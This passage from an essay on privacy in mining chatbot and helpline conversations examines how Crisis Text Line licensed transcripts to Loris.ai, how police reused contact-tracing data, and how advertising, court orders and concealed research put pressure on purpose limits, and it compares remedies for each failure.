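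A notice could cause harm if it led someone like Dana to hide a plan to hurt herself. The company should therefore show it at a calm moment, offer every group the same crisis help, and let an independent committee stop the experiment if people in one group sought help less often. Staging a leak to see how users react would be unethical, but researchers could use Penney's method to compare chatbot use before and after a real scandal, such as the 2026 reports that contractors were reading ChatGPT users' messages, if the companies released the figures.

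## Do the data stay with their stated purpose?

Dana might read an honest notice, decide she doesn't mind the company counting distressed users, and keep confiding. She would then rely on the company to keep its promise for years, perhaps under new managers or a new owner. Critics of mining expect function creep, in which an organisation gradually uses data for purposes beyond the one it announced. The nearest precedent is Crisis Text Line, an American charity that promised never to allow commercial use of its conversations. Less than two years later, it licensed them to a company it had helped to found.

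### The promise and the research programme

Crisis Text Line began in August 2013. Anyone in the United States can text it at any hour, and a trained volunteer replies. By January 2018, its volunteers had held more than 1.7 million conversations with about 846,000 people, on subjects from bullying to suicide. *Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships* (Pisani, Kanuri and colleagues, 2019) describes a pilot in which the charity opened these records to universities. The pilot cost about $900,000, with funding from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation. More than 100 teams applied, and the charity accepted 20.

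The safeguards were strict. Staff removed names, addresses and social media handles, and obscured other revealing details, such as the name of a texter's university. Each team needed approval from its institutional review board (IRB), and its university had to sign a contract accepting liability. Researchers received only the data their study required, for up to a year, on a remote computer from which they couldn't copy or export anything. Staff checked the results for breaches of confidentiality before publication. A data ethics committee of 15 people from 13 institutions helped write the rules and reviewed the applications.

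The charity also barred projects meant to make money. Asked on its website whether it was selling the data, it answered, "no commercial use. Never ever ever." But the contracts and technical barriers applied only to the researchers, and only its own promise kept the charity from doing what it had forbidden them to do.

### From the promise to Loris.ai

Tim Reierson, who volunteered for the helpline in 2020 and 2021, reports in *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”* (2024) that by 29 July 2017 the charity had taken down the promise and closed applications from researchers. On 3 August, it told the ethics committee that the programme would end on 30 September. Loris.ai, a for-profit company, was formed on 16 November and obtained a licence to use the charity's de-identified transcripts on 10 January 2018. The same person was chief executive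 of both organisations.

Pisani and colleagues write that the charity ended the programme because it cost too much money and staff time. The charity switched to a few trusted research partners and fellows who worked in its offices. There is no evidence that it closed the programme to make way for Loris. But in their paper, published in January 2019, they also report that the charity had considered creating a separate company to share data with researchers and decided against it. This may be accurate, since Loris had a different purpose, but readers were unlikely to guess that a spin-off company already had a licence to the data.

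The fullest account of why the board agreed comes from danah boyd, a technology scholar and founding board member. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022), boyd recalls that the board had refused to sell data to insurers and others. But volunteers kept saying that their training also helped them at work, and the founder proposed a business that would teach similar skills to companies' employees. The charity would own a significant share of the business, which some directors hoped would one day pay for crisis counselling. She voted in favour because she thought that people with better skills might reduce the need for a helpline, but she now says she would have voted against it.

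Loris sold customer service software. According to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*, the company said in August 2021 that the intelligence at the core of its product came from analysing nearly 200 million messages. The aim had changed from teaching people to handle distress to helping businesses answer customers, although Reierson's account suggests that Loris had planned this change by its launch in March 2018.

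Loris last accessed the data in early 2020, and the board froze the agreement after a change of leadership that year. Hardly any outsiders noticed the agreement until the news site Politico reported it on 28 January 2022. Three days later, the charity ended the agreement and asked Loris to delete the data, as it announced in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service*. Deleting transcripts doesn't necessarily remove what a company's software has already learned from them.

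### What texters had agreed to

Everyone who contacted the helpline received an automatic reply with a link to its terms of service. The terms mentioned sharing information with researchers "at universities and other institutions", and according to Reierson they gave the charity broad control over the data for any purpose. The charity could argue that texters had consented to the Loris licence. In *Former Crisis Text Line employee discusses controversy*, Reierson told Audacy that he remembers only one texter who asked about the terms, and that this person gave up on the conversation.

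boyd never thought the terms amounted to consent, and advised her colleagues to assume that nobody read them. Yet *Balancing Objectives in Counseling Conversations* (2020), a study of more than 1.5 million of the helpline's conversations, describes its access as "with the consent of the participants". Both descriptions can be true only if consent means no more than receiving a link.

Reierson doesn't think the helpline should have asked for consent more insistently at the start, because it would be wrong to ask someone in crisis. boyd agrees that consent has limits, and even thinks it would have been unethical not to use past conversations to train counsellors, since future texters would have received worse help. In Pisani, Gallo and colleagues' *Authors' Reply* (2025), most of the 2019 paper's authors concede that the terms could have explained research more simply, but stand by their guidelines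 because an IRB had to review every university study. That is a reasonable defence of the research, but it doesn't apply to Loris, which was developing a product and could use the data without such a review.

Better consent forms would not have prevented what happened. A texter who read the charity's website in 2016 would have seen a promise never to allow commercial use, and might have confided because of it. The promise failed because the charity could withdraw it and still use the conversations collected under it. If Dana agrees to a study of suicide risk, the company should have to keep her existing conversations under the terms she accepted, even if it later changes its policy for new ones.

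### Why anonymity did not answer the critics

The charity's main defence was that the data were anonymous. In *Response From Crisis Text Line*, its chief executive, Trujillo (2025), adds that the charity never made money from personally identifiable information, gained nothing financially from Loris and was open about the relationship. She says the charity reversed its position because technology and data ethics "evolved rapidly". That is hard to accept, because the charity had already called commercial use "gross" in 2016.

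The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, had supported the helpline's work with researchers and in 2018 called it a "model steward of personal data". When the story broke, the charity cited that praise in its defence. EPIC (2022) objected that it had discussed only academic research with the charity and had not known about the licence. It argued that no amount of scrubbing the data could justify extracting commercial value from people's most vulnerable moments.

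This is close to the contextual-integrity view, and many texters would probably share it. WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line’s Data Sharing* asks readers whether they would keep texting if a reply told them that their conversation would help a subsidiary build a customer-support tool. Gunther Eysenbach, who edits the journal that published the 2019 paper, thinks the helpline's "cardinal mistake" may have been to promise that no commercial entity would get the data and then assume that people happy to help researchers wouldn't mind commercial use. Eysenbach cites research in which people distrusted commercial uses of health data more than pure research. The ChatGPT users surveyed by Tran and colleagues did not clearly distinguish between the two, perhaps because they already regarded the company holding their data as commercial.

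That difference makes EPIC's rule awkward to apply to companions. Almost every companion company is for-profit and benefits commercially if a study of delusions makes its product safer. Banning every use with a commercial benefit would therefore stop companies from investigating their own faults. A narrower rule could let them use the findings to fix the chatbot, but not to sell data, target advertisements or keep users talking longer.

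### The committee that nobody told

Crisis Text Line had an ethics committee with respected outside members, which Eysenbach calls exemplary. But one of those members, the emergency physician Megan Ranney, says the charity didn't tell the committee that it had dropped the promise or that it was helping to create Loris. The committee could advise on requests from universities, but not on a decision the charity's leaders kept from it.

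Its chair, however, was the charity's chief data scientist, Bob Filbin. According to the journal's *Correction* (2024) to the 2019 paper, Filbin and another author on the charity's staff knew about the licence when they submitted the paper, but the other authors did not. In their reply, which Filbin also signed, the authors nevertheless state that nobody on the data advisory board "even knew about Loris.ai", which can be true only if the board didn't include its committee's chair.

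The parties also differ over how much this affects the paper. Pisani and colleagues consider Loris outside the paper's scope because it covered non-commercial research and Loris was founded after the pilot. Eysenbach treats the controversy as a separate debate that does not invalidate the guidelines, and the journal found no reason to retract the paper. He also writes that the charity's decision to share data with Loris emerged after publication, which could mislead readers because the licence predated the paper by a year. Reierson argues that the authors might have recommended binding limits on commercial use if they had known. He is probably right that the lack of such limits was the main gap in the guidelines, though most of the authors had no way of seeing it.

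The board did know, and it could have refused. In 2020, it also commissioned or revisited audits of privacy, data governance and the ethics of its data use. boyd, who chaired the board from that June until January 2021, says she deliberately put staff concerns ahead of changing the contract with Loris. The agreement ended only after a news report and public anger. Trujillo says that since 2023 an IRB has overseen the charity's in-house research as well. That is an improvement, but IRBs review research, so they might never see a licence for product development. A companion company's outside committee would need the right to see every proposed use of the data and to veto new ones.

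### What the research produced

Some benefits went directly to texters. Popular Science's *How Crisis Text Line Is (Carefully) Sharing What Users Say* reports that software moved people who mentioned wanting to die to the front of the queue. The charity also found that anxiety among young people peaked between seven and nine in the evening, when school counsellors are usually at home. In March 2020, it saw more conversations but less suicidal thinking, which fits what Brülhart and colleagues found in helplines around the world.

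*Spatiotemporal patterns of youth isolation and loneliness in the US* (Lucero, Sugg and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 183,379 conversations about loneliness with people under 25. The study compared the monthly share of conversations about loneliness across telephone area codes and looked for increases too large to be chance. It found seven regional clusters, all between May and July 2020, where loneliness came up 29 to 47% more often than elsewhere. The largest increases were mainly in the southern states, and Hispanic and Black texters made up a larger share of the conversations inside the clusters than outside.

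A health department could have used that finding to decide where to send help in the summer of 2020, but the paper appeared in December 2024, so it is useful for planning for another emergency. The results also cover only people who contacted one helpline and answered its survey, and a mobile number's area code may not show where its owner lives.

Other researchers have studied how to improve the counselling itself. *Hanging in the Balance* (2025) looks for pivotal moments by comparing 500 conversations in which the texter dropped out with 500 that ended properly. *Adapting from Downturns* (2026) uses more than 1.5 million conversations to study how volunteers' skills develop over time. This would be impossible if the charity deleted each conversation after a few weeks.

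*EMPATH* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used software to assign one of 37 emotions to each message in 2,478 conversations about grief with Black texters. The software labelled a quarter of the texters' messages hopeless, and the most common step towards recovery was from hopelessness to hope. The researchers ran the software on their own secure machines and sent nothing to outside AI companies. They acknowledge that it sometimes misread African American English. In one case, a parent described feeling alone and hiding their pain from their children, and the software labelled the message "hopeful".

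These studies show that researchers can learn worthwhile things from confidential conversations, though there is less evidence that the findings have changed policy. None of the benefits depended on Loris, and universities have continued to publish studies of the data since the licence ended.

### Police and contact-tracing data

Governments have also broken promises about health data. In 2020, Singapore introduced TraceTogether, an app and wearable token that recorded which people had been near one another. Ministers said the government would use the data only to trace COVID-19 infections. In January 2021, after more than three quarters of residents had joined, the government told Parliament that the police could obtain the data under ordinary criminal investigation law and had already done so in a murder case. After public criticism, Parliament passed a law in February that let the police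 keep using the data for as long as the programme lasted, but only to investigate seven categories of serious crime.

German law was stricter, but it didn't prevent misuse. Restaurants and bars used the Luca app to log their guests, and the infection-protection law prohibited using such data to investigate crimes. After a man suffered a fatal fall near a restaurant in Mainz in November 2021, police obtained the details of 21 guests through the local health department and contacted them as possible witnesses. Luca encrypted its records so that its operator couldn't read them alone. The operator said the health department got around this by pretending that someone at the restaurant had been infected. Prosecutors later apologised.

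Singapore's ministers made a promise that the law didn't support, and officials in Mainz ignored a law that protected the guests. In both cases, investigators wanted the data for an understandable reason, which is how function creep usually begins. A company with a file of distressed users could expect similar requests whenever one of them went missing or was suspected of a crime.

### Present pressures on chatbot records

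Advertising puts the most persistent pressure on the data's stated purpose, because it gives companies a reason to reuse conversations every day. Gross and van Kolfschooten, in *Advertising to the distressed*, note that Grok began carrying advertisements in August 2025 and that ChatGPT has been testing them since February 2026. They fear that someone who confides about anxiety could be profiled as a "stress reactor" and then see advertisements for expensive therapy apps.

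Their evidence that this could happen is stronger than their evidence that it does. Of the four privacy policies they quote, Character.AI's allows tailored advertising and Google's allows sharing non-identifying information with advertisers. The passage from OpenAI's policy covers service providers such as hosting companies and doesn't mention advertisers. When OpenAI announced its advertising test in January 2026, it said it would not sell users' data to advertisers or show advertisements near conversations about health or mental health. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant to choose advertisements in most countries, but it said it would leave out sensitive subjects such as health.

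These exclusions are welcome, but they require software to recognise which conversations are about mental health. A company must label Dana's message to keep advertisements away from it, just as it would to count distressed users. If revenue falls, a manager can change the rule about advertisements without building anything new.

Courts can also override a company's promise to delete conversations. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have erased, including ones that users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company over copyright and wanted to search the conversations for copies of their articles. The order also covered conversations that had nothing to do with the articles, such as those in which people had confided about a divorce or an illness. The duty to preserve new conversations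 ended that September, but OpenAI had to keep the ones it had already saved. In January 2026, a district judge upheld an order to give the plaintiffs 20 million de-identified conversations.

Companies also pass some conversations to the police on their own initiative. In August 2025, OpenAI said it might report users who posed an imminent threat to others, but was not reporting cases of self-harm, to respect users' privacy. Companies have since come under pressure to report more. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, it emerged that OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier without telling the police. The company promised to refer such cases more readily. In the Florida case described earlier, Anthropic did contact the authorities.

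A company has good reasons to report someone who is about to kill. But each tragedy it fails to prevent makes a rule limited to such cases harder to defend, and staff who already review messages for a study of suicide might come under pressure to report what they read.

### Harm found and not published

A company can keep data within its stated purpose and still hide what it learns. Meta is the best-documented example in social media. In 2021, former employee Frances Haugen released internal research on Instagram, including a slide that read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Meta replied that the research was limited and that many teenagers said Instagram helped them. Meta may be right, but outsiders could weigh the evidence only because Haugen leaked it.

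Court filings that became public in November 2025 describe a stronger study. In a project Meta began in 2020, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to the school districts suing the company, Meta then halted the work and didn't publish the result. Meta says it stopped because the study was flawed. That is plausible, because participants knew they had given up Facebook and may have expected to feel better. But publishing the study with its flaws would have let other researchers judge the result.

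The evidence about AI companies is thinner. WIRED reported in December 2025 that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left, partly because they thought the company had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms. OpenAI said it had expanded the scope of that research. There is no comparable documented case of a company mining companion conversations, finding serious harm and concealing it. But successful concealment would leave no public record, and OpenAI's weekly estimates of distress show only that one company has sometimes chosen to publish.

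Companion companies could adopt a remedy from medicine by registering each study of harm before they run it, so that a missing result would be visible. In 2004, New York's attorney general sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, accusing it of hiding trials that cast doubt on the safety and effectiveness of its antidepressant Paxil for children and teenagers. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to post summaries of its trials online. Since 2007, US law has required companies to register many drug trials and report their results in a public database.

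### Which remedy would have prevented which failure

Four remedies come up repeatedly, and the table compares what each would have done in the cases above.

| Failure | Purpose limit in law | Deletion after counting | Separate custody | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis Text Line's licence to Loris.ai | Yes, if it barred commercial reuse | Partly, by leaving fewer old transcripts | Yes, if the custodian could refuse | Possibly, if they applied to charities |
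| Police use in Singapore | Yes, if it also bound the police | Partly, for older records | No, because police could compel the custodian | No, because access was legal |
| Police use in Mainz | No, because the law already forbade it | Partly, if deletion came before the request | No, because the health department gave way | Possibly, by deterring officials |
| Advertising based on chats | Yes | Partly, because the chat itself remains | Yes for research data, but not for the company's own copy | Yes, if larger than the profit |
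| Court-ordered retention | Only if it also bound the courts | No, because a court can suspend deletion | No | No |
| Unpublished findings | No | No | Yes, if the custodian published | Yes, if publication was compulsory |

Purpose limits work best against a company's voluntary reuse of data, and in one case a contract was enough to prevent it. The British text service Shout, which uses Crisis Text Line's software, shared anonymised data with the American charity under an agreement that allowed their use only to provide and improve that software. Both organisations told the BBC that none of the British data went to Loris. American texters had only a promise on a website. A law could give companion users the protection that Shout negotiated, as the European Health Data Space does for the data it covers.

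Deletion is the only remedy that doesn't depend on anyone's good behaviour later. But Crisis Text Line had to store conversations so that texters could return hours later and another counsellor could take over, and an AI companion needs past conversations for similar reasons. Deleting data after the count would therefore remove only the labels and copies made for the study. It would also make mistakes harder to check, and an unscrupulous company could use it to destroy evidence of harm, so companies should have to keep their methods, error rates and totals.

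Under separate custody, as in the Sentinel System, a company must go through a custodian without a financial interest before it can use the data in new ways. The custodian needs the power to refuse, which Crisis Text Line's committee lacked. Mainz's health department had that power but helped the police anyway. Separate custody is most useful for preventing concealment, because a custodian who receives the totals can publish them without the company's approval.

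Penalties make the other rules credible. BetterHelp, an online therapy company, promised to keep users' health information private, then shared it with Facebook, Snapchat and others for advertising. In 2023, the FTC required the company to pay $7.8 million and banned it from sharing health data for advertising. In the Loris case, a member of the Federal Communications Commission asked the FTC to investigate Crisis Text Line's consent practices, but the FTC's powers generally don't extend to genuine charities. A law on conversation mining should therefore cover everyone who holds the records, including charities.

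If lawmakers fine a company whenever it finds that its chatbot has encouraged delusions, its lawyers may advise it not to look. The company would have less reason to avoid looking if the fines were instead for failing to run a required count of such cases, hiding the result or using the data to sell something.
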